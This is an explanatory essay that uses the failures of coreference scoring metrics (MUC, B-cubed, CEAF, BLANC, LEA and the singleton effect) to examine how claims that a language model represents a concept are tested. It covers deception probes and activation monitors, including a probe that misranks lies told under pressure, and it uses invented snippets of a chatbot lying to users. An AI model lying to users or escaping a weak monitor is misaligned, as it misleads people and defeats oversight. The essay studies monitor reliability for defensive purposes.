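# What errors in coreference scoring teach about testing claims that a model represents a concept

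## What do coreference clusters and claims about a model's concepts have in common?

Coreference resolution is the natural language processing task of grouping the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. Researchers usually judge a system by comparing its groups with those made by human annotators. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have to make a similar comparison. For example, if they find activity inside a language model that responds to deceptive text, they have to show that it responds to the deception and not to something that often accompanies it. Over three decades, coreference researchers have learned how a bad match can still get a high score. Much, but not all, of what they learned also applies to interpretability.

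### Coreference in two sentences

An expression that refers to something is a mention. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, illustrate the task with a two-sentence news item about a banker. In the first sentence Victoria Chen, finance chief of Megabucks Banking, sees "her pay" jump as "the 38-year-old" becomes president of "the company". In the second, "she" turns out to have come to Megabucks from a rival, Lotsabucks. A human reader sorts the nine mentions into four clusters:

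- Victoria Chen, her, the 38-year-old, she
- Megabucks Banking, the company, Megabucks
- her pay
- Lotsabucks

These human-made groupings are the key clusters, which many papers call gold clusters. Researchers score a system's output against them. A cluster with one member, such as the last two, is a singleton. The mention "her" is inside "her pay" but belongs to a different cluster. A system must find the mentions and group them, and it can do well at one and badly at the other.

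Now suppose (the errors are invented) that a system also returns four clusters, but these four:

- Victoria Chen, her, she
- the 38-year-old
- Megabucks Banking, the company, Megabucks, Lotsabucks
- her pay

In these response clusters, the system has split the mentions of Victoria Chen between two clusters and merged the rival bank with her employer, perhaps because the names look alike. The way words look is a poor guide to coreference in real text too. *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution* (Cattan, Eirew and colleagues, 2021) gives news reports in which the verb "name" refers to two different nominations for surgeon general, while "name" and "approached" refer to the same one.

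Precision is the share of what the system put in a group that belongs there. Recall is the share of what belongs in the group that the system put there. The merged bank cluster has four members, three of them right, so its precision is 3/4. It contains every mention of Megabucks, so its recall is 1. For the main Chen cluster the figures swap: precision 1, recall 3/4. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean,

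$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and comes to 6/7, about 0.86, in both cases. So merging costs precision, splitting costs recall, and F1 alone doesn't reveal which of the two went wrong. The singleton "her pay" meanwhile gets full marks although the system grouped nothing to earn them. All this assumes that someone has already decided which response cluster to hold against which key cluster, and the common coreference scores settle that in different ways.

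### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the numbers, so every activation has a single value along it. Much of the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. A direction is the simplest such subspace.

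A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a typical deception probe. The model receives the same factual statement once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, and a logistic regression learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement ends up true.

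A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is called a latent. Training doesn't name the latents, so someone has to look at the text on which a latent is active and propose a description.

Automated interpretability scoring tests such descriptions in bulk. A second language model reads the description and predicts where the latent will be active, and the score measures how well the predictions match the latent's actual activity. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), the 2023 version by Bills and colleagues measures this agreement as a correlation.

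Steering changes activations instead of reading them. Researchers push the activations along a direction, or turn a latent up or down, and watch how the output changes. Some latents steer behaviour much better than others, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a latent's connections to later parts of the model help predict which latents steer well.

Oikarinen and colleagues use the word unit for any such part of a model that yields one number per input: a neuron, a direction, a latent, the output of a probe. The word stretches easily to a cluster of activations, which either contains an input or doesn't. Precision and recall then apply to units as well. The precision of a unit is the share of the inputs on which it is active that contain the concept, and its recall is the share of the inputs containing the concept on which it is active. In an example of theirs, a neuron is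 active on pets, and the test set consists of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. For the concept "pet" the neuron has perfect precision and recall. For "animal" its precision is still 1, but its recall is 1/2, since three of the six animals leave it inactive. For "dog" its recall is 1 and its precision 2/3. (Oikarinen and colleagues attach the two names the other way round, because they grade the description as a predictor of the neuron and not the neuron as a detector of the concept.)

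### Three things "represents" can mean

A concept claim is a statement that some part of a model's internal activity represents a named concept. "Represents" can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that someone could recover the concept from the activations. A successful probe shows this much. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their example. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

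A stronger claim is that a unit tracks the concept, meaning that its activity changes with the concept and not with other things that usually occur alongside it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, argues that accuracy can't establish this. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let $N$ be the same for the food. One probe outputs $T$. Another outputs $T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. On the second probe, every review that praises the service scores at least 1, and every other review scores at most $\alpha$. Both probes therefore rank all the reviews that praise the service above all the rest, which gives them a perfect AUROC (the chance that a random positive example outranks a random negative one, also written AUC). Yet only the second probe's output changes when a review stops praising the food and its view of the service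 stays the same.

This happens with real probes. Klein trained probes for service on reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed 90 percent of the time, then tested them on pairs of reviews in which human writers had reversed only the opinion of the food. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, among probes statistically tied with the most accurate one, reversing the food opinion moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the distance between bad and good service. With training data that broke the correlation, the average shift for the near-best probes fell to between 2 and 28 percent, though scores for individual reviews still moved. So what the probe tracked depended heavily on the researcher's training set. The tests covered linear readouts of two mid-sized models and no SAE latents, so the size of the problem elsewhere is unknown.

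When a study claims that a model tracks something, the name it gives that thing often implies more than the evidence supports. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) is careful about how it names its finding. The study found information about whether a sentence is coherent, which grows through the layers and predicts the model's own verdict. Calling this a representation of impossibility may be too specific, because the model often lumped different kinds of incoherence together as paradox. This suggests that it registers a broad disturbance in the sentence more readily than the particular source.

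The strongest of the three claims is that the model uses the unit, meaning that the unit's activity contributes to what the model does next. Philosophers also treat use as a separate requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria by Harding (2023), who requires both that a pattern of activations carry information about something and that the system use this information in its task. Use is hard to show. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue demonstrably changed the decisions of three models, and structure related to the cue could be recovered from their activations, but none of three methods gave evidence of use that held up against that method's control. A fourth model later passed on one measure.

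Among the three claims, the one about use does not imply the one about tracking. Steering along a direction labelled "refusal" could well change how often a model refuses even if the direction mixes refusal with, say, formality, which would make the label wrong. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention supports only the claim that intervening on that direction changes refusal under the tested conditions.

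### The correspondence

Coreference scoring bears mostly on the tracking claim, because that claim compares two sets of inputs.

| Coreference resolution | Concept claims |
|---|---|
| Mention | Input: a token, a sentence or a conversation |
| Entity | Concept |
| Key cluster | Inputs that people label as containing the concept |
| Response cluster | Inputs on which a unit is active |

For concept claims, splitting means that several units each cover part of one concept, and merging means that one unit is active on several concepts. The table is an argument by analogy, since no published study appears to have applied a coreference score to a concept claim.

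The closest counterpart to coreference scoring is probably ConceptX, a method by Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues described in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022). They grouped the activations of seven BERT-era models on 25,000 different words in context into 1,000 clusters per layer, then compared each cluster with human categories such as parts of speech, suffixes and word meanings. Depending on the model, between 43.6 and 72.4 percent of the clusters matched a category, with a match defined as at least 90 percent agreement. These clusters correspond to the response in coreference scoring, and the human categories correspond to the key. The key is less reliable here because trained classifiers, rather than annotators, labeled the test text for parts of speech and several other categories.

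### Where the correspondence is weak

Standard coreference clusters don't overlap. "She" refers to Victoria Chen, so it can't also refer to the bank. But a single message to a chatbot can be deceptive, polite and in French, and accurate units for those three concepts should all be active on it. A score designed for groups that don't overlap therefore has to be changed before it can be used for concepts. One can score each concept as a separate yes-or-no question, but then the score no longer measures how an error about one concept affects another.

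Concepts also come in degrees, and so does a unit's activity. A researcher has to pick a threshold to get a set of inputs from a unit, and precision and recall both depend on that threshold. Coreference has a mild form of the same problem. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, points to work on inherently ambiguous mentions and on pairs of mentions whose referents are nearly, but not exactly, identical.

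A bigger difference is that concept claims usually have no agreed key. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome, and argues that the field lacks examples it can label with confidence. For example, it is unclear whether a model is deceptive if its developers fine-tuned it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, since it may only have acquired a reflex. It is also unclear how to label a model that plays a liar because the prompt set up a story. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is honest. One response is to choose narrower targets, as *AgentDecept* (2026) does with separate labels for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

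Coreference keys can also be disputed. Porada shows that datasets define coreference differently. One annotated only people, organisations and three kinds of place, while another included nearly any noun phrase and even some verbs. But these disagreements are mostly about borderline cases. Nobody doubts that "she" refers to Victoria Chen, whereas even the examples of deception that researchers treat as central are in doubt.

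Finally, whether a coreference cluster is right depends only on what the text means, whereas the claim that a model uses a unit is about what would happen if the unit's activity were different. This is a causal claim, so settling it requires an intervention, not just a measure of the overlap between two sets of inputs.

### Why it matters for safety

Developers increasingly want to monitor a model's activations while it works. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is because more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read only text may therefore catch less, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

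The simplest such monitor is a unit with a threshold, so any error in the claim about the unit carries over to the monitor. Natarajan and colleagues ran the standard deception probe described above on the model Gemma 2 9B. On a dataset in which the prompt openly tells the model to lie, the probe reached an AUC of 0.984. On MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, its AUC was 0.374 for questions about known facts. Chance is 0.5, so more often than not the probe gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Part of the failure may come from the key, since Smith and colleagues use an example from another part of MASK to show how hard it is to tell strategic deception from role-play. But a developer who had validated the probe on the first dataset alone would have had good reason to deploy it, and would then have read its low scores on lies told under pressure as a sign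 of honesty.

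## How do the main coreference scores work, and why do they disagree?

All the common coreference scores produce a precision, a recall and an F1, but they count different things. *How to Evaluate Coreference in Literary Texts?* (2024) divides them into scores based on links between mentions, such as MUC and LEA, and scores based on the mentions themselves, such as B-cubed and CEAF. MUC, B-cubed and CEAF remain the usual choices, according to *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* (2026). Researchers proposed nearly every score to fix a fault in an older one.

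An invented example with ten items, a to j, is enough to make them disagree. The key clusters are

$$\{a,b,c,d\},\ \{e,f\},\ \{g\},\ \{h\},\ \{i\},\ \{j\}.$$

Four systems return four different responses:

- All singletons: ten clusters with one item each.
- One cluster: all ten items together.
- The split: {a,b} and {c,d} instead of {a,b,c,d}, and everything else right.
- The merge: {a,b,c,d,e,f} instead of the two larger clusters, and everything else right.

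Each system finds exactly the ten items in the key, so it can differ from the key only in how it groups them. In the formulas, $K$ is the set of key clusters, $S$ is the set of response clusters, $|k|$ is the number of items in cluster $k$, and $k \cap s$ is the set of items that $k$ and $s$ share. The formulas give recall, and swapping the key and the response gives precision.

### MUC: missing links

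The oldest of these scores is named after the Message Understanding Conference, which included a coreference task in its sixth edition in 1995. The organisers' original scorer relied on the specific links annotators had recorded. An annotator might record the cluster {A,B,C,D} as the pairs A–B, B–C and B–D, but many other sets of three pairs describe the same cluster. If a system returned A–B and C–D, both pairs were right and one link was missing, so its recall should have been 2/3. The scorer gave a different figure because the key listed only one of these sets.

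Vilain, Burger and colleagues, in *A Model-Theoretic Coreference Scoring Scheme*, compared clusters instead of listed pairs. It takes at least $n-1$ links to hold $n$ items together. If a response cuts a key cluster into several pieces, it takes one link fewer than the number of pieces to join them up again, and those are the missing links. With $p(k)$ as the set of pieces into which the response cuts $k$,

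$$\text{Recall}_{\text{MUC}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in K} \left(|k| - |p(k)|\right)}{\sum_{k \in K} \left(|k| - 1\right)}.$$

In words, recall is the share of the links needed to build the key that the response supplies.

The key in the example needs 3 links for the large cluster and 1 for the pair, 4 in all. The split is missing one of them, which makes its recall 3/4. Its own clusters need 3 links, all correct, so its precision is 1 and its F1 0.857. The merge supplies all 4 key links, but its own clusters need 5, and the one that joins the two true groups is wrong. That gives a precision of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.889. One cluster also has perfect recall, with a precision of 4/9 and an F1 of 0.615. All singletons supplies no links at all and gets 0. (Strictly, its precision is 0/0, which scoring software reports as 0.)

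### B-cubed: the average over items

*Description of the UPenn CAMP System as Used for Coreference* (Baldwin, Morton and colleagues, 1998) made two complaints about MUC. It gives no credit for correctly leaving an item on its own, since a singleton contains no links, and it treats all wrong links alike. The paper's example has twelve items in key clusters of five, two and five. One system wrongly joins a cluster of five to the pair, and another wrongly joins the two clusters of five. MUC gives both a precision of 9/10, even though the second error wrongly groups more items.

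Their remedy was B-cubed, which the literature usually attributes to two of the co-authors, Bagga and Baldwin. They in turn credited the main idea to Alan Biermann of Duke University. The calculation starts from a single item $m$. If $k(m)$ is its key cluster and $s(m)$ its response cluster, its recall is the share of $k(m)$ that is also in $s(m)$. The score is the average over all $N$ items:

$$\text{Recall}_{B^3} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m} \frac{|k(m) \cap s(m)|}{|k(m)|} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k \in K} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{|k \cap s|^2}{|k|}.$$

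The second form has a square because each of the $|k \cap s|$ items in an overlap has the same recall, $|k \cap s|/|k|$, and the sum adds that recall once for each item.

With every item weighted equally, B-cubed precision on the twelve items is 0.76 for the smaller error and 0.58 for the larger one. Baldwin and colleagues also tried giving every cluster the same total weight, which they thought suited web search, and the gap shrank to 0.80 against 0.75. The choice of weights can therefore matter about as much as the choice of score. When they scored their own system with both methods, precision barely changed, from 81 percent under MUC to 78 under B-cubed, but recall dropped from 45 to 31. They traced the drop to the system's failure to connect large clusters that belonged together, because MUC had counted each failure as a single missing link.

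In the ten-item example, the split leaves each of a, b, c and d with half of its true cluster and doesn't affect the other six items. Recall is $(4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 6)/10 = 0.8$, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.889. Under the merge, precision is 4/6 for each of a to d, 2/6 for e and f, and 1 for the singletons. Mean precision is 0.733, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.846. Putting every item in its own cluster now gives an F1 of 0.75, and putting all ten in one cluster gives 0.387.

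### CEAF: one-to-one matching

B-cubed gives the one-cluster response a recall of 1, since every item is in the same cluster as all the items it belongs with. Luo (2005), in *On Coreference Resolution Performance Metrics*, considered this absurd because the response doesn't contain any of the key clusters. He traced the problem to how MUC and B-cubed both intersect each key cluster with the whole response, which allows one big response cluster to get credit several times. Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, are less sure that the recall is wrong. They say that whether the response deserves full recall for keeping the right items together depends on the evaluator's point of view.

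Luo also tested a working system on the official test documents of the 1995 conference, varying a setting that controlled how many clusters it produced. When the number of clusters dropped from 483 to 113, the system had merged nearly everything it could. The MUC F1 rose from 0.857 to 0.902, while Luo's own score fell from 0.768 to 0.445.

That score, the Constrained Entity-Alignment F-Measure or CEAF, allows each key cluster at most one partner in the response, and each response cluster at most one in the key. Among all such pairings, it uses the one with the highest total similarity, $\Phi^*$. Then

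$$\text{Recall}_{\text{CEAF}} = \frac{\Phi^*}{\sum_{k \in K} \phi(k,k)},$$

where $\phi$ measures how similar two clusters are. Luo offered two versions:

$$\phi_m(k,s) = |k \cap s|, \qquad \phi_e(k,s) = \frac{2\,|k \cap s|}{|k| + |s|}.$$

Mention-based CEAF uses $\phi_m$, the number of shared items. The denominator is the number of items in the key, so the score is the share of items that ended up in the right cluster. Entity-based CEAF uses $\phi_e$, the F1 between the two clusters. A cluster compared with itself gets 1, so the denominator is the number of clusters. Trying every pairing would take far too long for an ordinary document, so Luo's earlier report, *A Performance Metric for Coreference Resolution*, repeatedly picked the most similar remaining pair, which can miss the best overall pairing. The published version used the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, which always finds the best one.

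In the split, {a,b,c,d} can be matched with only one of its halves, at a similarity of $2 \times 2/(4+2) = 2/3$, and the other half is left unmatched. {e,f} and the four singletons match perfectly, so the total similarity is 5.667. Dividing by the 6 key clusters gives a recall of 0.944, dividing by the 7 response clusters gives a precision of 0.810, and F1 is 0.872. In the merge, the cluster of six is matched with {a,b,c,d} at a similarity of 0.8, and {e,f} is left unmatched. The total of 4.8 gives a recall of 0.8, a precision of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.873. Putting every item in its own cluster gives an F1 of 0.633, and putting them all in one cluster gives 0.163. Mention-based CEAF counts 8 of the 10 items as correctly clustered in both the split and the merge, so both score 0.8.

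### BLANC: links and non-links

By 2010, different studies were using different scores. In *BLANC*, Recasens and Hovy (2010) objected that none of the scores was fully adequate and that their values weren't comparable. They went back to the Rand index, a general measure from 1971 for comparing clusterings. A pair of items is a link if both are in the same cluster and a non-link if they are in different clusters. The Rand index is the share of all pairs that the key and response classify the same way.

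The plain Rand index fails on coreference data because almost all pairs are non-links. The ten items form 45 pairs, and in the key only 7 are links and 38 are non-links. A system that returns only singletons agrees with the key on those 38 pairs and gets a Rand index of 0.844. The merge recovers every true link but scores lower, at 0.822.

BLANC prevents the non-links from swamping the links by scoring the two kinds of pair separately and averaging. Luo, Pradhan and colleagues (2014), in *An Extension of BLANC to System Mentions*, write it with $C_K$ and $C_S$ for the links in the key and the response, and $N_K$ and $N_S$ for the non-links:

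$$F_C = \frac{2\,|C_K \cap C_S|}{|C_K| + |C_S|}, \qquad F_N = \frac{2\,|N_K \cap N_S|}{|N_K| + |N_S|}, \qquad \text{BLANC} = \frac{F_C + F_N}{2}.$$

Each of the two parts is an F1. Recall for the links is $|C_K \cap C_S|/|C_K|$, and recall for the non-links is calculated the same way. The original definition worked only if the system had found exactly the mentions in the key, but the 2014 extension removed that restriction.

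On the example, the split has 3 links, all correct, so $F_C = 6/10 = 0.6$. It finds all 38 true non-links but adds 4 false ones, so $F_N = 0.95$ and the average is 0.775. The merge has 15 links, 7 of them correct, so $F_C = 14/22 = 0.636$. Its 30 non-links give $F_N = 0.882$, for an average of 0.759. The merge scores higher on links and the split on non-links, so their ranking depends on the choice to weight the two equally. All singletons drops to 0.458 and one cluster to 0.135.

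### LEA: correct links, weighted by size

Moosavi and Strube proposed LEA, the Link-based Entity-Aware metric, in 2016, partly because B-cubed, CEAF and BLANC can all reward a system for finding a mention even when none of its links for that mention are correct, and partly because CEAF matches clusters one to one. They illustrated the matching problem with a key cluster of eight mentions from a news commentary, all referring to the American administration. One response found all eight but divided them into two groups of four, and another found only one of the groups. Entity-based CEAF gave 0.444 to the first response and 0.667 to the second, though the first contains everything in the second and more. CEAF can match the key cluster with only one group, so the additional group earns no credit and lowers precision.

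LEA multiplies the size of each key cluster by the share of its links that the response got right. A cluster of $n$ items has $\text{link} = n(n-1)/2$ links, so unlike MUC, LEA counts every pair and not just the minimum needed to hold the cluster together:

$$\text{Recall}_{\text{LEA}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in K} \left( |k| \times \sum_{s \in S} \frac{\text{link}(k \cap s)}{\text{link}(k)} \right)}{\sum_{k \in K} |k|}.$$

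A singleton has no links to other mentions, so Moosavi and Strube give it one link to itself, which counts as correct only if the mention is a singleton in both the key and the response. They also allow weights based on something other than size, such as entity type. On the eight mentions, the formula gives the divided response an F1 of 0.600 and the incomplete one 0.353, the opposite of their order under CEAF.

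In the ten-item example, the split keeps 2 of the 6 links in {a,b,c,d}. Weighted by size, that cluster contributes $4 \times \tfrac{2}{6} = 1.33$, the pair contributes 2 and the four singletons contribute 4 in total. Recall is therefore 0.733, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.846. In the merge, 7 of the 15 links in the cluster of six are correct, so that cluster contributes $6 \times \tfrac{7}{15} = 2.8$ and precision is 0.68. Recall is 1, so F1 is 0.810. Putting every item in its own cluster gives an F1 of 0.40, all from the four true singletons, and putting all ten items in one cluster gives 0.247.

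### Why the split and the merge change places

The F1 values side by side are:

| Response | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, mention | CEAF, entity | BLANC | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All singletons | 0 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.458 | 0.400 |
| One cluster | 0.615 | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.247 |
| Split | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Merge | 0.889 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.873 | 0.759 | 0.810 |

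Only MUC ranks one cluster above all singletons, and only MUC clearly ranks the merge above the split. B-cubed, BLANC and LEA put the split first. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (2023) shows that MUC, B-cubed and CEAF fit one general scheme, in which a score matches parts of the response with parts of the key. So the disagreement must come from the choice of parts and the restrictions on matching them. This example is small enough to trace the disagreement through the algebra.

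Under MUC, F1 is twice the number of correct links divided by the total number of links in the key and the response. That gives 6/7 (0.857) for the split and 8/9 (0.889) for the merge. Each response contains one error, but the merge scores higher because joining clusters adds links, which makes the error a smaller fraction of the total. The sizes of the clusters don't matter. If the system had joined {e,f} to the singleton {g} instead of to {a,b,c,d}, its MUC F1 would still be 0.889.

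Under B-cubed, sizes are what matters. Suppose a system wrongly joins, or wrongly separates, two groups with $p$ and $q$ items. Adding up the losses of the individual items, the cost is

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

items' worth of precision for a join, or of recall for a separation. The split separates two groups of 2, which costs 2 items out of 10. The merge joins groups of 4 and 2 and costs 2.67. B-cubed doesn't, then, favour splitting as such. The merge in this example just happens to involve larger groups. Joining {e,f} to {g} would cost only 1.33 and bring the F1 to 0.929, which is better than the split.

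LEA behaves similarly. As long as both groups have at least two items, the cost of joining or separating them comes to

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q-1},$$

which is 2.67 for the split and 3.2 for the merge. The denominator is smaller by one than in B-cubed because LEA doesn't count an item's presence in its own cluster as a success. This makes every such error somewhat more expensive, and it is why both responses get lower scores from LEA than from B-cubed.

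Entity-based CEAF gives the split and the merge almost the same F1. Its F1 is $2\Phi^*$ divided by the number of key clusters plus the number of response clusters, so an F1 of 1 would need a total similarity $\Phi^*$ of 6.5 for the split, which has 7 response clusters, and 5.5 for the merge, which has 5. The split falls short by 0.83 and the merge by 0.70, and each shortfall is about 13 percent of the total needed. The two F1 scores therefore differ by less than 0.001, but this is a coincidence of the cluster sizes and doesn't show that the two errors are equally bad.

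### How often it matters on real systems

On real test sets, the scores usually agree more closely than this. Porada notes that MUC, B-cubed and CEAF are often highly correlated there. Luo and colleagues compared BLANC with the other scores across all the systems in the CoNLL shared tasks of 2011 and 2012, two competitions that ranked systems by an average of MUC, B-cubed and entity-based CEAF. The correlations of the F1 values ranged from 0.919 to 0.966.

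However, two scores can correlate highly and still rank systems of similar quality differently. The entries ranged from very weak to strong (the 2011 English systems had BLANC scores from 6 to 49 percent), and almost any sensible score will rank the strongest above the weakest. Among the fourteen English entries of 2012 that Moosavi and Strube rescored, xu came fifth under MUC and LEA, seventh under B-cubed and eleventh under entity-based CEAF. Luo and colleagues also expect lower correlations on data that includes singletons, which the CoNLL data leaves out.

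Some of the disagreement between published figures came from differences in how researchers implemented the scores. The papers that introduced B-cubed and CEAF gave no example in which the system had missed some mentions or invented others, so later researchers handled those cases differently. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) compares the results for a key cluster {a,b,c} and a response cluster {a,b,d}. One variant of B-cubed gives a precision of 1, although d is wrong. Another gives 0.556, and the original formula gives 0.444. The official scorer for the two competitions had used another variant, with a bug in it. When Pradhan and colleagues rescored the entries with the original formulas, the B-cubed values fell considerably, though the rankings stayed much the same. So anyone who compares two papers' B-cubed scores has to check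 that they used the same software.

Even when everyone uses the same formulas, the scores differ more if the response misses or invents mentions. In the worked example that accompanies the scoring software, the key is {a,b,c} and {d,e,f,g}, and the response is {a,b}, {c,d} and {f,g,h,i}. F1 ranges from 0.36 under BLANC to 0.53 under mention-based CEAF. Moosavi and Strube calculate that LEA gives the same clusters a recall of 0.24 and a precision of 0.33, for an F1 of about 0.28.

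### The same ten items as snippets of text

The ten items can also represent snippets of a chatbot's output, with the clusters as candidate concepts. (The snippets are invented, and each has exactly one concept, which is rare in real text.) In a, b, c and d, the chatbot lies to a user. In e and f, it is sarcastic, so it writes something false but doesn't mean to mislead anyone. The other four are a recipe, a weather report, a line of code and a train timetable. The key therefore contains "lying", "sarcasm" and four concepts with one example each. Each response cluster contains the snippets that share the same most active latent.

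The split describes a dictionary with one latent for lies about prices and another for lies about what the chatbot has done. The merge describes a dictionary with a single latent for both lies and sarcasm, which a researcher looking only at a to d might well label "lying". Used as a monitor, the merged latent would catch all four lies but raise two false alarms. Either latent from the split would miss two lies but raise no false alarms. A developer who knew about both split latents could combine them to catch all four lies, but the merged latent alone gives no way to filter out the sarcasm.

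MUC would rank the merged dictionary first, LEA would rank the split one first, and entity-based CEAF would score them equally. None of these rankings reflects how much harm a missed lie or a false alarm would do. Porada points out that MUC and the related scores don't take into account what the expressions mean. Suppose e and f were cases where the chatbot deliberately leaves out something the user needs to know, rather than sarcasm, and the annotators had still put them in a cluster of their own. The merged latent would then represent something close to deception in general, which may be what the developer wants to monitor, but every number in the table would stay the same.

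The one-cluster response corresponds to a latent that is active on all text. The all-singletons response corresponds to a dictionary in which every latent is active on only one snippet, so no two of the four lies share a latent. That dictionary's B-cubed score is 0.75.

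## Can a score be high when nothing has been grouped?

B-cubed gives 0.75 to a dictionary that never puts two snippets together, and a short calculation explains the number. Suppose a response contains all $N$ correct mentions and leaves each in a cluster of its own. Precision is 1, because no mention shares a cluster with a wrong one. A mention whose key cluster has $n$ members gets a recall of $1/n$, so the members of each key cluster contribute exactly 1 between them, and

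$$\text{Recall}_{B^3} = \frac{|K|}{N}.$$

In the ten-item example that is 6/10, which gives an F1 of 0.75. The score for grouping nothing therefore depends only on the key, and it is higher when the annotators marked more singletons.

### The singleton effect

Correct one-member clusters, or singletons, raise a score although they require no grouping. Cattan and colleagues call this the singleton effect. They measured it on ECB+, a collection of news reports in which the annotators marked singletons as well as larger clusters. Their baseline received the correct event mentions and put each one in its own cluster. Its F1 was 62.3 on B-cubed, 54.0 on entity-based CEAF, 35.0 on LEA and 0 on MUC. The LEA score is about the percentage of event mentions in the test set that are singletons. The CoNLL average (the mean of MUC, B-cubed and entity-based CEAF) was 38.8. When they left singletons out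 of the scoring, these scores were all 0.

A floor of 38.8 is harmful mainly because it raises some systems' scores more than others. Cattan and colleagues show this with two invented systems and a key of ten mentions. Five of the mentions are singletons ("News", "Emory University", "confirmed", "yesterday", "announcement"), and the rest form a cluster of two and a cluster of three, one for each of two nominations. System S1 finds all ten mentions but puts "announcement" and both nominations into one cluster of six. System S2 keeps the nominations apart, and its only grouping error is to add "announcement" to one of them. However, it misses two of the other four singletons and gets the boundaries of the remaining two wrong, with "News that" for "News" and "Emory" for "Emory University".

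| System | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, entity | LEA | CoNLL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, singletons left out | 75.0 | 53.1 | 44.4 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| S2, singletons left out | 85.7 | 83.9 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| S1, singletons counted | 75.0 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 69.0 | 76.8 |
| S2, singletons counted | 85.7 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 50.0 | 59.2 |

S2 groups mentions better than S1 and scores 29 points higher when singletons are excluded, but it scores nearly 18 points lower when they are included. Under B-cubed, including singletons raises S1's precision from 0.36 to 0.63 because four perfect singletons enter the average, and lowers S2's recall from 1 to 0.6 because four of the ten mentions are missing from its output. Entity-based CEAF changes the most because it weights every cluster equally and five of the seven key clusters have one member.

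The effect also shows up in real systems. Three systems that received the correct mentions lost 10 to 12 points of CoNLL average when singletons no longer counted. Their ranking by this average stayed the same, but the best system's lead over the second grew from 1 point to 3. Under entity-based CEAF, the best system scored below the second with singletons (77.0 against 77.8) and above it without them (59.2 against 56.4).

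Kübler and Zhekova (2011), in *Singletons and Coreference Resolution Evaluation*, had already isolated the cause. They deleted the singletons from the output of their own system, UBIU, on English data from a 2010 competition, but kept all its links and left the singletons in the key. The B-cubed F1 fell from 70.78 to 12.89. MUC stayed at about 30, with a recall of about 20 percent, so the system had scored 70.78 under B-cubed while finding only about a fifth of the links. The deletion made almost no difference (83.62 against 83.68) under the scorer of a 2011 competition, which first adjusts the output and the key so that they contain the same number of mentions. A baseline that linked no mentions scored 83.2 under B-cubed in the 2010 competition.

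### Whether singletons deserve credit

There is a serious case for counting mentions that are left ungrouped. A system has to decide that no other mention in the text refers to the same thing as "announcement", and that decision can be wrong. "Algorithms for Scoring Coreference Chains", which introduced B-cubed, criticizes MUC partly because it gave no credit for correctly leaving a mention ungrouped.

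Cattan and colleagues answer that a score without singletons still penalizes these mistakes. A system loses precision if it attaches a true singleton to a cluster or joins two singletons, as S2 did over "announcement", and it loses recall if it wrongly leaves a mention alone. The score leaves out only the credit for finding the mention, which they propose to report separately as an F1 for exact matches with the annotated mentions. The separate scores show that S1 is better at finding mentions (100 against 66.7) and S2 is better at grouping them (86.5 against 57.5). *Streamlining Cross-Document Coreference Resolution* (Cattan, Eirew and colleagues, 2020) adds a practical reason for leaving singletons out. People use coreference to combine information from several mentions, and a singleton has nothing to combine.

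Kübler and Zhekova reach a similar compromise. They want singletons in the training data, because a realistic system has to handle them, but not in the key used for scoring.

### Latents that respond to a single token

The nearest parallel in interpretability is a latent that is active on only one token. If that token is "trainers", the description "the word trainers" predicts the latent's activity almost perfectly. The latent then gets a high automated interpretability score, although nobody has shown that the model connects different words by their meaning.

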